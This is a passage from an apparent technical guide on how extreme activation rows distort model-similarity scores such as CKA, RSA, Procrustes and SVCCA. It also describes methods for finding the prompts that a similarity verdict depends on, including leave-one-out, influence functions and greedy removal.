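- In the start-token case, both models have start tokens 100 times as long as other rows, in 512-token sequences with a bulk PR of 25. Linear CKA rises from 0.20 to 0.9999.
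- In the long-prompt case, one prompt among 64 is 10 times the typical length in one model and ordinary in the other, and the bulk's PR is 16. Linear CKA falls from 0.95 to 0.21.

Each of the other scores below starts from the same bulk values, 0.20 and 0.95. The results are approximate calculations for a roughly Gaussian bulk, not measurements on real models.

### RSA with Pearson correlation

RSA depends on the same inner products as linear CKA. As *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) sets out, the squared distance between rows $a$ and $b$ is $K_{aa}+K_{bb}-2K_{ab}$. A long row has a very large $K_{aa}$, which enters its distance to every other row. If a share $e$ of the rows is extreme, the share of pairs that include at least one of them is

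$$f = 1-(1-e)^2 = 2e-e^2$$

The share of pairs that extreme rows affect is therefore almost twice their share of the rows. If 5 per cent of the rows are extreme, they affect 9.75 per cent of the pairs, and if 29.3 per cent are extreme, they affect half of the pairs.

Pearson correlation uses the distances themselves, so one row can control the score. For the square and the stretched square, Pearson RSA is 0.65. Adding a fifth point at (0, 0, 10) in both models raises it to 0.98. If the fifth point is at (0, 0, 10) in one model and at the centre in the other, the score drops to −0.55, because that point has the longest distances in the first model and fairly short ones in the second.

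For larger probe sets, let $\Delta$ be the gap between the average distance to an extreme row and the average distance within the bulk, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the distances within the bulk. The weight of the extreme pairs is

$$w = \frac{f\Delta^2}{\tau^2}$$

Extreme activations change a bulk Pearson RSA correlation of $\rho$ to $(\rho+w)/(1+w)$ when both models share them, and to $\rho/\sqrt{1+w}$ when they are extreme in only one model. The weight $w$ is large because distances within a high-dimensional bulk are nearly equal, averaging about $\sqrt{2}\,s$ with a standard deviation of only about $s/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$. In the long-prompt case, $w$ is 37, which lowers Pearson RSA from 0.95 to about 0.15. In the start-token case, $w$ is about 950, which raises the score from 0.20 to 0.999. The breakdown point is $1/n$, as for linear CKA.

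### RSA with Spearman correlation

Spearman correlation replaces each distance with its rank. An extreme row's distances take the top ranks, and moving the row further out cannot raise them any more. If the ranks run from 0 to 1, Spearman correlation equals 1 minus six times the average squared difference between a pair's two ranks. Shared extremes push the bulk's pairs into the lower $1-f$ of both rankings, which shrinks their rank differences by that factor. Since these pairs also make up only $1-f$ of the list, the score becomes approximately

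$$1-(1-f)^3(1-\rho)$$

When the rows are extreme in one model and ordinary in the other, Spearman RSA is $(1-f)^2\rho$. It therefore changes only from 0.20 to 0.21 in the start-token case and from 0.95 to 0.89 in the long-prompt case.

The protection weakens as the share of extreme rows grows. When 5 per cent of the rows are shared extremes, a bulk score of 0.3 becomes nearly 0.5. Extreme rows lower the score most when they lie far out in one model and near the centre in the other, because their pairs then rank highest in one list and lowest in the other. Such pairs can bring a perfect score down to 0 once they make up 20.6 per cent of the list, which takes about 11 per cent of the rows. When 29.3 per cent of the rows are extreme, half the pairs are too, and shared extremes can raise a bulk score of 0 to 0.75 or more.

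Ranks also give little protection in very small probe sets. In the five-point example, Spearman RSA moves from 0.87 to either 0.97 or exactly 0, because one of the five rows affects four of the ten pairs.

Comparing Pearson and Spearman RSA is a quick check for extreme rows. In *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), maps of brain similarity made with the two methods had a correlation of 0.99, as one would expect if no small group of rows dominated. A wide gap between the two scores in an audit is a reason to look at the longest rows.

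### Cosine distance

Cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two rows, ignores the rows' lengths. A start token whose row is a hundred times as long as the others therefore counts like any other token, so even Pearson RSA can change only a little.

Extreme columns remain a problem. If a column swings between 60 and −60 while the other entries are small, every pair of rows has a cosine close to 1 or −1. RSA then compares little more than the signs in that column. If a column stays near 60, all the cosines are close to 1. The small remaining differences are roughly proportional to squared Euclidean distances in the other columns, so row length affects the score again.

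Centring removes the constant column but can restore the extreme rows' influence. Suppose each prompt has 40 tokens and its start token's row is 100 times as long as the others. The start tokens pull the mean 2.5 typical row lengths away from the ordinary rows. Centring then gives every ordinary row the same large shift away from the start tokens, so two unrelated ordinary rows have a cosine of about 0.86, while an ordinary row and a start token have a cosine of about −0.93. Pairs with a start token stand out again, and Pearson RSA is again close to 1. An auditor who uses cosine distance should therefore report whether the rows were centred first and whether the mean included the start tokens.

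### Orthogonal Procrustes

For extreme rows at one point outside the bulk's directions, $X^\top Y$ splits into a bulk part and a rank-one part. The nuclear norm of the whole is the sum of the two parts' norms. If $p$ is the cosine form of Procrustes on the bulk and the extremes are shared, the score on all rows is

$$\frac{p+q}{1+q}, \qquad q=g^2e$$

Extreme rows have less weight in Procrustes than in linear CKA, where $r = g^2e\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ and the score depends on $r^2$. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that CKA sums the squares of the singular values that describe what two models share, while Procrustes sums the singular values themselves, so the largest one dominates less.

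In the start-token case, $q$ is 19.5 and Procrustes rises from 0.20 to 0.96. In the long-prompt case, Procrustes falls from 0.95 to 0.69. For a single row to count as much as the bulk in Procrustes, it must be 8 times the typical length among 64 rows and 32 times among 1,000. In linear CKA with a PR of 25, the row only has to be 3.6 times the typical length among 64 rows and 14 times among 1,000. A single row can still push Procrustes to either end of its range, so the breakdown point is again $1/n$.

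Davari and colleagues recommend using several scores alongside CKA and name Procrustes as one that is easy to interpret. This helps when one-sided extremes have lowered CKA, because Procrustes then falls less. It helps less with shared extremes, since *Contravariance Theory* proves that Procrustes must also be high when linear CKA is close to 1. A CKA of 0.9999 and a Procrustes score of 0.96 on the same rows are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence.

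The scale also affects how alarming a result looks. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) scales both matrices to unit norm and reports 1 minus half the Procrustes distance. The start tokens raise this score from 0.37 to 0.86.

In the raw, unscaled distance, by contrast, two matching extreme rows add only the square of the difference between their lengths. If fine-tuning makes the start tokens 5 per cent longer, this adds about $0.05s^2$ per row to the squared distance in 512-token sequences, compared with $1.6s^2$ from a bulk with $p=0.2$. Shared extremes therefore do not hide the changed bulk. But a one-sided extreme adds its whole squared length, so a single one can make the distance arbitrarily large.

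### CCA and SVCCA

CCA gives every direction the same weight, regardless of its variance. Making a shared extreme row longer can therefore create at most one additional canonical correlation close to 1. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, this raises the average correlation by about 0.0002.

Changing arbitrary rows also has a limited effect on CCA. Changing one row in one model alters a single direction in the space spanned by that model's columns, so the sum of the canonical correlations can change by at most 1, or by at most 2 if the row changes in both models. With $d$ dimensions, moving the average correlation from one end of its range to the other would take at least $d/2$ rows, which is about 10 per cent of 20,000 rows in a 4,096-dimensional layer. This resistance is of little use in the long-prompt case, where there are far fewer rows than dimensions and CCA cannot distinguish any two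 models.

SVCCA loses this protection because it first discards directions with little variance. Shared start tokens account for $q/(1+q)$ of the variance, which is 95 per cent in the start-token case, so an auditor who keeps 99 per cent of the variance still keeps most of the bulk. If the bulk consists of 25 equally strong components, about 20 remain. The start tokens add one correlation of nearly 1, which raises the score from 0.20 to about 0.24.

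With 40-token prompts instead, $q$ is 250 and the start tokens account for 99.6 per cent of the variance. SVCCA then keeps only one component in each model. Both components mainly separate start tokens from everything else, so the score is close to 1.00 regardless of the bulk. SVCCA can go from almost unaffected to useless when $q$ passes 99. A single row with a large enough norm can push $q$ past 99, so the breakdown point is $1/n$. Auditors should always report how many components the 99 per cent rule kept.

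### Nearest-neighbour overlap

With Euclidean distance, a far row changes few neighbour lists. Its own list becomes almost meaningless, and it drops out of the lists it used to be in. A typical row is one of the $k$ neighbours in $k$ lists, so the score changes by at most about $2/n$. The long prompt lowers the overlap from 0.95 to about 0.92, and the start tokens change it by less than 0.01.

A row near the centre of the bulk can distort the overlap far more. It lies at a distance of about $s$ from every other row, while other rows typically lie $\sqrt{2}\,s$ apart. With 1,000 rows and a PR of 100, a central row is closer to almost every row than that row's tenth-nearest neighbour is. Such a row is called a hub. If a row becomes a hub in only one model, it replaces one neighbour in nearly every list, which lowers the overlap by up to $1/k$. Ten such hubs are enough to fill every list of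 ten neighbours and bring the overlap close to 0, while ten rows that are hubs in both models raise it close to 1. The breakdown point is therefore about $k/n$, or 1 per cent in this example. The rows responsible have unusually short centred vectors, so a screen for long rows would miss them.

Long rows can become hubs too if the auditor finds neighbours by inner product. A very long row has a larger inner product with every row on its side of the origin than any ordinary row does, so it appears in about half the neighbour lists. In a set of 1,000 rows, 20 outliers split about evenly between the two sides are enough to fill whole lists of ten. If those rows are extreme in only one model, the overlap between the two models' lists falls close to 0.

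The score also depends on how a paper counts the overlap. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich divide the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists combined. If one neighbour in ten changes, this gives 9/11, or 0.82, instead of 0.90. They use cosine similarity on centred activations, so the warning above about the mean also applies.

### CKA with an RBF kernel

Once a row is far away, its RBF kernel value with every other row is practically 0, and moving it further changes nothing.

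The effect on CKA follows from treating the kernel values as inner products in another space. With the bandwidth $\sigma$ set to the median distance, a typical pair in the bulk has a kernel value $\kappa = e^{-1/2}$, or 0.61. In the new space, the average squared distance of the bulk rows from their mean is then $1-\kappa$, and that of a far row is $1+\kappa$. The largest possible length ratio is

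$$g_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{1+\kappa}{1-\kappa}}\approx 2$$

A start token 100 times as long as the other rows thus counts as if it were only twice as long. The earlier formula for the extreme-point weight still applies, with this $g$ and the participation ratio (PR) of the kernel matrix, which is about 40 when the bulk's PR is 25. RBF CKA stays at 0.20 in the start-token case and falls only from 0.95 to 0.93 in the long-prompt case.

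Groups of extreme rows can still change the score. In 40-token prompts, where 2.5 per cent of the rows are start tokens, a bulk score of 0.20 rises to 0.44. If 10 per cent of the rows are shared extremes at one point, it rises to 0.90. The median distance is reliable only while extreme rows affect fewer than half the pairs, which requires them to make up less than 29.3 per cent of the rows.

This dependence on group size explains a result from the two-cube test described earlier, in which Davari and colleagues also computed RBF CKA. With $\sigma$ at the median distance or half of it, the RBF score fell below 0.2, as linear CKA did. The test moved half of the rows, which changed half of all pairs, so the drop shows sensitivity to large groups and is consistent with the kernel's limit on the effect of a single row.

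At a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, the score did not change, but this is weak evidence of robustness. A typical pair then has a kernel value of about 0.000004, so each row is similar only to itself. Even two unrelated models would both have kernel matrices close to the identity matrix, and the CKA between them would be close to 1. Davari and colleagues also warn that such a narrow kernel captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships.

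Wide kernels have the opposite problem. The largest length ratio is about twice the bandwidth measured in median distances, so it is about 4 at a bandwidth of two medians, 10 at five and 20 at ten. RBF CKA with a very wide kernel therefore behaves much like linear CKA. An audit report that specifies only "RBF kernel" omits the bandwidth, which determines how robust the score is.

Nguyen and colleagues tested image networks with smaller groups of dominant images. They compared a linear kernel, a cosine kernel and RBF kernels at six bandwidths, from 0.2 to 10 times the median. In one batch of 128 images, 14 were dominant in a wide network and 2 in a deep one. These images affected every kernel, though the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks of similar layers. Removing the dominant images eliminated the blocks under every kernel.

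Fourteen images are 11 per cent of the batch. Even with the length ratio limited to 2, a group of that size has a weight of roughly 1 to 3, depending on how close together its members are. The finding therefore agrees with the calculation. An RBF kernel at the median distance protects well against one odd prompt, but not against odd inputs that make up a tenth of the probe set.

Bounding each row's effect also doesn't protect against someone who can retrain the model. Davari and colleagues trained a small image network to change its RBF CKA scores between layers while keeping its outputs the same. Making all the layers look similar lowered accuracy from 85.9 to 85.4 per cent, and making them look dissimilar lowered it to 84.3 per cent. When they examined one of the manipulated networks, they found that it had moved a group of points from a single class away from the rest, although nothing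 in the training specified this method.

### Debiased linear CKA

Debiased CKA corrects the upward bias that standard CKA has when there are few rows. It sets the diagonals of both inner-product tables to zero and adjusts the sums so that shifting every row by the same vector has no effect. We can therefore place the bulk's mean at zero again.

A single extreme row of length $gs$ that is orthogonal to all the bulk rows has an inner product of 0 with each of them and $g^2s^2$ with itself. Debiasing deletes that large entry because it is on the diagonal, so the row counts as if it lay at the bulk's mean, however long it is. In the long-prompt case, debiased CKA is about 0.94, compared with 0.21 for standard CKA.

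Two extreme rows that point the same way also have an inner product of $g^2s^2$ with each other, and that entry is off the diagonal. In general, $m$ such rows produce $m^2$ large entries, of which only $m$ are on the diagonal. The extreme-point weight changes from $r$ to

$$r\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{m}}$$

Debiasing removes all the weight of a single extreme row, but only 29 per cent when there are two such rows and 0.1 per cent when there are 500. There are hundreds of start tokens, and their activations point in almost the same direction, so the debiased score in the start-token case is still 0.9999.

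Even a single extreme row can distort debiased CKA if it overlaps with the bulk. Suppose fine-tuning lengthens an ordinary prompt's activations without changing their direction. The row's inner products with the other rows are then $g$ times their usual size, and they are off the diagonal. Their squares add up to about $2g^2/n$ times the bulk's total. If one row out of 64 is 10 times the typical length, this ratio is 3.1, compared with 39 for standard CKA. Debiasing thus weakens the effect of such a row, but a long enough one can still bring debiased CKA close to 0, and two that point the same way can bring it close to 1.

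The experiments of Nguyen and colleagues confirm that debiasing does not remove the effect of grouped extremes. They used the debiased estimator throughout, in batches of 256 images for linear CKA, and still found the blocks. In the training run where the top 1 per cent of images accounted for the whole block, an average batch contained two or three of these images. Debiasing did not remove their products with one another, which were large because their activations pointed in similar directions. The brain study mentioned above also used debiased CKA, and attributes the differences between CKA and RSA to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant components.

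### Distance correlation

Distance correlation replaces the squared distances implicit in linear CKA with plain distances, so the weight of a far row grows in proportion to its length instead of the square of its length. For shared extremes at one point, this weight is roughly $2.8\,g\,e\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$. The start tokens raise the score from 0.20 to 0.91, and the long prompt lowers it from 0.95 to about 0.67. These errors are smaller than those of linear CKA, but an auditor would still draw the wrong conclusion from the start-token error.

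Leyder and colleagues studied a family of such scores by raising each distance to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. They prove that the influence function can be unbounded when $\alpha$ is above 1. It is bounded at $\alpha=1$, which gives ordinary distance correlation, and when $\alpha$ is below 1 it falls back towards zero for very distant points. The breakdown point is still $1/n$ for every $\alpha$.

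The opening section explained why these two results are compatible. Leyder and colleagues give a simpler example, based on the trimmed mean. Leaving out the lowest and highest tenth of the values gives an average with a breakdown point of 10 per cent. If those values instead get a weight of $1/n^2$, the difference disappears in very large samples, so the influence function stays the same. But in any actual sample, a single large enough value can still shift the average by any amount despite its tiny weight, so the breakdown point falls to $1/n$.

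They think distance correlation may be the first natural estimator to combine a bounded influence function with a breakdown point of zero in the limit. Conversely, a correlation computed on normal scores, which replace each value with the matching quantile of a normal distribution, has an unbounded influence function but a breakdown point of 12.4 per cent. The breakdown point is more useful for an audit because it allows for rows of any length.

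In their simulations, they added one outlier to 200 pairs of independent values and tested for dependence. As the outlier moved away, the standard test found dependence far more often than it should have, while the results of versions based on transformed data hardly changed. The distortion was strongest for normally distributed data and weakened when the clean data already contained large values, since the outlier then stood out less.

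Hallin, La Vecchia and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion of "Robust Distance Covariance"*, note that the original paper's proofs cover only pairs of single variables and that nobody has studied the robustness of distance covariance between vectors. This matters for activations because each row is a vector with thousands of entries. The weakness to extreme values carries over to vectors because, as Leyder and colleagues point out, one can move a vector along a single axis in the same way. But no one has yet proved that the influence function is bounded for vectors. Hallin and colleagues also ask how much statistical efficiency the more robust versions lose, which the original paper did not examine. Nordhausen and Radojičić (2025), in *Discussion to the paper 'Robust Distance Covariance'*, agree that the classical version has some robustness but not enough.

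### Comparison of the scores

When no rows dominate, the choice of score often matters less. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025) compared 64 image models and found high correlations among linear CKA, RBF CKA with a narrow kernel and Spearman RSA. If these scores disagree sharply in an audit, extreme rows are one of the first things to check. Agreement between linear CKA and Pearson RSA is weaker evidence that extreme rows are not a problem, because they distort both scores in the same direction.

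| Score | Start-token case (bulk 0.20) | Long-prompt case (bulk 0.95) | Rows that can make it uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Debiased linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.94 | 1 to lower it, 2 to raise it |
| RSA, Euclidean, Pearson | 0.999 | 0.15 | 1 |
| RSA, Euclidean, Spearman | 0.21 | 0.89 | about 11% to lower it from 1 to 0 |
| Procrustes, cosine form | 0.96 | 0.69 | 1 |
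| CCA | 0.20 | unusable with so few rows | at least half the number of dimensions |
| SVCCA, 99% of variance | 0.24, but 1.00 with 40-token prompts | about 0.95 | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, Euclidean | 0.20 | 0.92 | about $k$, near the bulk's centre |
| RBF CKA, σ = median distance | 0.20 | 0.93 | no single row; 10% can raise 0.20 to 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.91 | 0.67 | 1 |

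## Finding which datapoints carry a score

The screening steps identify unusually long rows, but they don't measure how much a particular score depends on them. To measure that, an auditor removes rows and recomputes the score on the rest. Choosing which rows to remove together is hard because even a probe set of 400 prompts contains about a billion sets of four, which is too many to test.

### Leave-one-out

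Leave-one-out analysis removes one row from both activation matrices, recentres them, recomputes the score, and repeats this for every row. The auditor then plots the changes in score. If removing a row lowers the score, that row was making the models look more alike. The method works for any score. For RSA, removing an input means deleting its $n-1$ distances from both lists.

For linear CKA there is a shortcut. Let $K$ and $L$ be the centred inner-product matrices of the two models, and let $\langle K,L\rangle$ be the sum of the products of their matching entries, which is the numerator of CKA. Removing row $i$ and centring again changes the numerator to

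$$\langle K,L\rangle - 2\kappa\sum_j K_{ij}L_{ij} + \kappa^2K_{ii}L_{ii}, \qquad \kappa=\frac{n}{n-1}$$

Putting $K$ in both places gives the new $\|K\|^2$, and putting $L$ in both gives the new $\|L\|^2$. All $n$ exact leave-one-out scores therefore take little more computation than the original score.

When the square and the stretched square each have a fifth point at (0, 0, 10), the fifth row has $\sum_j K_{ij}L_{ij} = 5{,}120$ and $K_{ii}L_{ii} = 4{,}096$. Removing the fifth point lowers the numerator from 6,480 to $6{,}480-12{,}800+6{,}400=80$ and CKA from 0.989 to 0.857. Removing any one of the corners instead raises CKA slightly, to 0.994, so the plot has one point far from the other four.

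If no row stands out in the plot, several extreme rows may be masking one another, or the score may reflect the whole probe set. For example, *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong random noise in one of two otherwise identical representations lowers their CKA. If the noise affects every row, removing a few rows will not restore the score.

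### The influence function of linear CKA

The influence function gives a quick estimate of the same changes and shows where they come from. It is easiest to derive from the covariance form of CKA, which *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* gives for the equivalent RV coefficient:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{A}{\sqrt{BC}},\qquad A=\|\Sigma_{XY}\|_F^2,\quad B=\|\Sigma_{XX}\|_F^2,\quad C=\|\Sigma_{YY}\|_F^2$$

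Here $\Sigma_{XY}$ is the covariance matrix between the two models' dimensions, and $\Sigma_{XX}$ and $\Sigma_{YY}$ are the covariance matrices within each model.

Suppose we move a tiny fraction of the data to a point whose mean-centered activations are $x$ in one model and $y$ in the other. As this fraction increases from zero, $\Sigma_{XY}$ initially changes at the rate $xy^\top-\Sigma_{XY}$, and the numerator $A$ changes at the rate $2x^\top\Sigma_{XY}\,y-2A$. $B$ and $C$ change in the same way, with their own covariance matrices.

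The chain rule combines these three rates into one for CKA, a step that Alam and Wang (2016), in *Identifying Outliers using Influence Function of Multiple Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis*, describe for any statistic built from simpler ones. The relative change in CKA is the relative change in $A$ minus half the relative changes in $B$ and $C$. The constants cancel, leaving

$$\mathrm{IF}(x,y)=\mathrm{CKA}\left[\frac{2x^\top\Sigma_{XY}\,y}{A}-\frac{x^\top\Sigma_{XX}\,x}{B}-\frac{y^\top\Sigma_{YY}\,y}{C}\right]$$

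For a row $i$ that is already in the data, this becomes

$$\mathrm{IF}_i=n\cdot\mathrm{CKA}\left[\frac{2\sum_jK_{ij}L_{ij}}{\langle K,L\rangle}-\frac{\sum_jK_{ij}^2}{\|K\|^2}-\frac{\sum_jL_{ij}^2}{\|L\|^2}\right]$$

Apart from the factor of 2, the three fractions are the row's shares of the three sums that make up CKA. A row raises the score if its share of the numerator is larger than the average of its shares of $\|K\|^2$ and $\|L\|^2$. The influences of all rows add up to zero. Removing row $i$ should change CKA by about $-\mathrm{IF}_i/n$.

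Doubling both $x$ and $y$ multiplies the influence function by four, so its size has no upper limit. The largest absolute value of an influence function, known as the gross-error sensitivity (*Robust Distance Covariance*, 2024), is therefore infinite for linear CKA.

Statisticians have used influence functions of this kind to flag outliers in kernel CCA, a version of canonical correlation analysis that replaces inner products with a kernel. Alam, Fukumizu and Wang (2017), in *Influence Function and Robust Variant of Kernel Canonical Correlation Analysis*, derived the influence function of a squared canonical correlation $\rho^2$. If $f$ and $g$ are a datapoint's values on the two correlated variables, it is

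$$2\rho fg-\rho^2f^2-\rho^2g^2$$

As with CKA, the function has one product between the two datasets and one squared term for each. It is unbounded for a linear kernel and bounded for kernels such as RBF. Alam and Wang extended the method to more than two datasets and tested it on simulated data with 5 per cent contamination and on combined genetic and brain-imaging data. In an audit, this extension could compare a reference model with several fine-tuned versions at once. Alam and Wang also note that an outlier may be a correct observation.

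### Why the estimate fails for very long rows

The influence function is a linear approximation, but the score curves sharply for very long rows. In the five-point example, it predicts that removing the fifth point will lower CKA from 0.989 to 0.973, but the true value is 0.857. The linear estimate omits the term $\kappa^2K_{ii}L_{ii}$ from the exact formula. This term grows with the fourth power of the row's length when the row is extreme in both models.

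For a single shared extreme with extreme-point weight $r$ in both models, the closed formula for CKA gives the size of the error:

$$\frac{\text{estimated change}}{\text{true change}}\approx\frac{2}{1+r^2}$$

The influence function's estimate is about right at a weight of 1, but it is only a fifth of the true change at a weight of 3 and a fiftieth at a weight of 10. In the earlier example, one of the 64 prompts is 10 times the typical length. If that prompt is extreme in both models, the influence function predicts that removing it will lower CKA from 0.98 to 0.95, but CKA actually falls to 0.30. If it is extreme in only one model, the predicted rise is from 0.15 to 0.30, but CKA actually rises to 0.95.

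The extreme row still has by far the largest influence in these examples, because the other rows' influences shrink too. An auditor can therefore use the influence function to choose candidates, as long as the result itself comes from an exact recalculation.

Predicting a new row's effect on the score from the bulk alone is riskier. If the row lies in a direction in which neither model's bulk varies, all three products in $\mathrm{IF}(x,y)$ are zero, however long the row is. But the true effect of a shared extreme depends on $r^2$, and so on the square of its share of the data, which a linear approximation around a share of zero misses.

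### Masking

Even exact leave-one-out fails when extreme prompts mask each other. The example here has 64 prompts with a PR of 16, and two of the prompts have activations that are 10 times the typical length and point in the same direction. In the first column of results, the bulk differs between the two models and both prompts are extreme in both models. In the second, the bulk is similar, and both prompts are extreme in one model but at the bulk's mean in the other.

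| Prompts removed | Shared extremes, bulk CKA 0.30 | One-sided extremes, bulk CKA 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.996 | 0.08 |
| Either one | 0.983 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.95 |

With shared extremes, removing either extreme prompt alone lowers the score by only 0.013, so an auditor might conclude that no prompt matters. Removing both lowers it by 0.70. Removing one cuts the extreme-point weight from 12.5 to 6.3, which is still enough to hide the contribution of the other prompts.

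Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, prove a similar result for linear regression. They consider $m$ identical copies of a datapoint, each with leverage $h$, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point's position lets it pull the fitted line. Removing all the copies changes a prediction by more than $m$ times as much as removing one. The exact ratio is

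$$\frac{m(1-h)}{1-mh}$$

With two copies, the ratio is 6 at a leverage of 0.4 and 51 at a leverage of 0.49. Hu and colleagues note that the idea should extend to clusters of similar points. In a similarity audit, the simplest such clusters are repeated prompts, like those in the guard-model audit described earlier.

The effects of extreme rows on the score can also offset one another. Suppose the bulk CKA is 0.60, one of the 64 prompts is a shared extreme, and another is extreme in only one model, in a different direction. With the same length ratio and PR as before, the score on all prompts is about 0.70, which looks unremarkable. Removing only the shared extreme lowers it to 0.09, and removing only the one-sided extreme raises it to 0.99. Leave-one-out makes both prompts easy to spot here, but the auditor has to remove both to recover the bulk score of 0.60.

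### Removing whole groups

An auditor can deal with masking by removing rows in groups that are likely to be extreme for the same reason. Suppose a probe set has 20,000 rows, of which 500 are start tokens 30 times as long as the others. The bulk PR is 25 and the bulk CKA is 0.20. The score is 0.9999, and removing one start token changes it by less than a millionth. An auditor who removed them one by one would have to delete 489 before the score fell below 0.90, whereas removing every row at the first token position at once lowers it to 0.20.

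Token position is the natural first grouping for a language model. Punctuation is another, since punctuation tokens can also have massive activations. If the start tokens and the full stops are both extreme, removing only one group can leave the score close to 1, so two groups can mask each other just as two prompts can. After removing a group, the auditor should leave it out, screen the remaining rows again, and test the next group.

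When each row is one prompt, useful groups to remove together include exact duplicates, paraphrases, prompts that share a template, and prompts from the same source or in the same language. As in the screening, removing the same number of random rows gives a baseline for each group.

Removing prompts can reveal dependence on a few extreme ones that paraphrasing would miss. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning with linear CKA at every layer on 150 prompts. The largest change is at layer 22, the third from last. Results correlate at 0.99 between the original and paraphrased prompts, and also at 0.99 across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. This is good evidence that the finding does not depend on exact wording. But if a template or topic makes some prompts extreme, their paraphrases may be extreme too,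 and the layer profile will look just as stable. Leaving out one family of prompts at a time would test whether the result depends on any one family.

### The smallest set that changes the conclusion

An audit usually turns a score into a verdict, so the most useful question is how few rows an auditor would have to remove to reverse that verdict. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, developed a method for answering this in economics. Applied to a similarity audit, it has four steps:

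1. Express the verdict as a margin that changes sign when the verdict does, such as CKA minus 0.90.
2. Compute every row's influence on that margin, which for linear CKA is $\mathrm{IF}_i/n$.
3. Sort the rows by influence and add up the predicted changes, starting with the row that does most to support the verdict, until their sum exceeds the margin.
4. Remove those rows and recompute the score exactly.

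If the verdict changes in the fourth step, the verdict certainly depends on the small set of datapoints the auditor found, even if the approximation was poor.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. The influence calculation identified one household, and removing it changed the estimate to 0.4 dollars. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars.

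A small removal set can exist without extreme points. Broderick and colleagues show that a conclusion can depend on less than 1 per cent of the data even when the statistical model is correct and nothing is unusual about the data. Whether removing a few points can change the conclusion depends on the margin relative to the spread of the influences. If the influences $\mathrm{IF}_i$ follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, removing the worst 1 per cent of rows moves the result by about $0.027\sigma$, and this figure does not shrink with more data.

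An auditor should report the new score as well as the number of prompts removed. A drop in CKA from 0.905 to 0.899 after removing three prompts means the original score was close to the threshold, whereas a drop from 0.996 to 0.30 after removing two means those two prompts were masking low similarity among the rest.

### When the search misses a set

The original method sorts the rows only once, so it has both weaknesses of the influence function. In the example with two shared extremes, it ranks the right prompts first but predicts that removing both will lower CKA by only 0.009, when the true fall is about 80 times as large. An auditor who relied on this prediction, instead of removing the two prompts and recomputing CKA, would wrongly call the verdict robust.

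Recomputing once is not always enough. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) tested several search methods on linear regressions in which removing at most 1 per cent of the data reverses the slope. The table shows three of these tests, in which a method succeeds if removing the points it selects actually reverses the slope.

| Arrangement of the data | Slope with all points | Slope without the outliers | Sort once by influence | Sort once by exact single removals | Remove one point at a time, then recompute |
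|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 points and one very distant point | about 1 | about −1 | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| 1,000 points and a distant cluster of 10 | 0.52 | −0.99 | fails | fails | succeeds |
| 1,000 points with almost no horizontal spread, and a cluster of 10 | 7.40 | −1.04 | fails | fails | succeeds |

In the first test, the distant point pulls the line so close to itself that its influence score falls almost to zero, and the method selects an ordinary point instead. Huang and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever a point is far enough away. They also prove that when two distant points are close together, the exact effects of removing each one alone can add up to almost nothing, while the effect of removing both stays large.

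The method in the last column is a greedy search. It removes the row with the largest exact effect, recalculates the effects of all remaining rows, and repeats. Huang and colleagues found no realistic dataset on which it failed. It suits linear CKA because the leave-one-out formula gives the exact effects at every step. The auditor should set the maximum number of removals in advance and make all of them, since the first few may barely change the score.

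A greedy search can still miss the best set. *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives a five-point regression where the greedy search first removes the single most influential point. The best set of three doesn't contain that point, and the search never puts a point back. The paper also gives a fast algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best set when the effect is a ratio of two sums over rows. The algorithm doesn't carry over directly to CKA, because removing rows $i$ and $j$ also removes their joint product $K_{ij}L_{ij}$, which belongs to neither row alone.

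Some row will always be the most influential, whether or not it is unusual. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) gives a test of whether the largest influence is greater than sampling variation would produce. The test leaves out the suspect set, splits the remaining data into blocks, finds the largest influence in each block, and fits a distribution to these maxima. The theory covers only linear regression, so in a CKA audit the same comparison can informally indicate whether a row is unusual, but its p-values would not be proven valid.

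### Reporting the result

Researchers have used removal sets to check AI evaluations. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Removing 0.003 per cent of the votes changed the top-ranked model. The method uses an approximation to find candidate votes, then removes them and recomputes the ranking. This confirms every fragile ranking it reports, but it can miss others.

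A similarity audit should keep the same distinction. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), a study of gene activity, reports the smallest share of observations whose removal should produce a stated change. For the example with two shared extremes and a threshold of 0.90, an auditor could write:

> Linear CKA was 0.996 on 64 prompts. Removing two of them (3.1 per cent, listed in the appendix) lowered it to 0.30, but removing any single prompt left it at 0.90 or higher.

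The last sentence is certain because exact leave-one-out tests the removal of each prompt individually. For larger sets, an unsuccessful search supports only a statement such as "a greedy search found no set of up to 5 per cent of the prompts that changes the verdict". If the search finds a set, its size is an upper limit on the number of prompts that must be removed to change the verdict, since a smaller set may exist.

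The auditor should look for rows whose removal weakens the claim, by lowering the score if the claim rests on a high one or raising it if the claim rests on a low one.

### A score for each input

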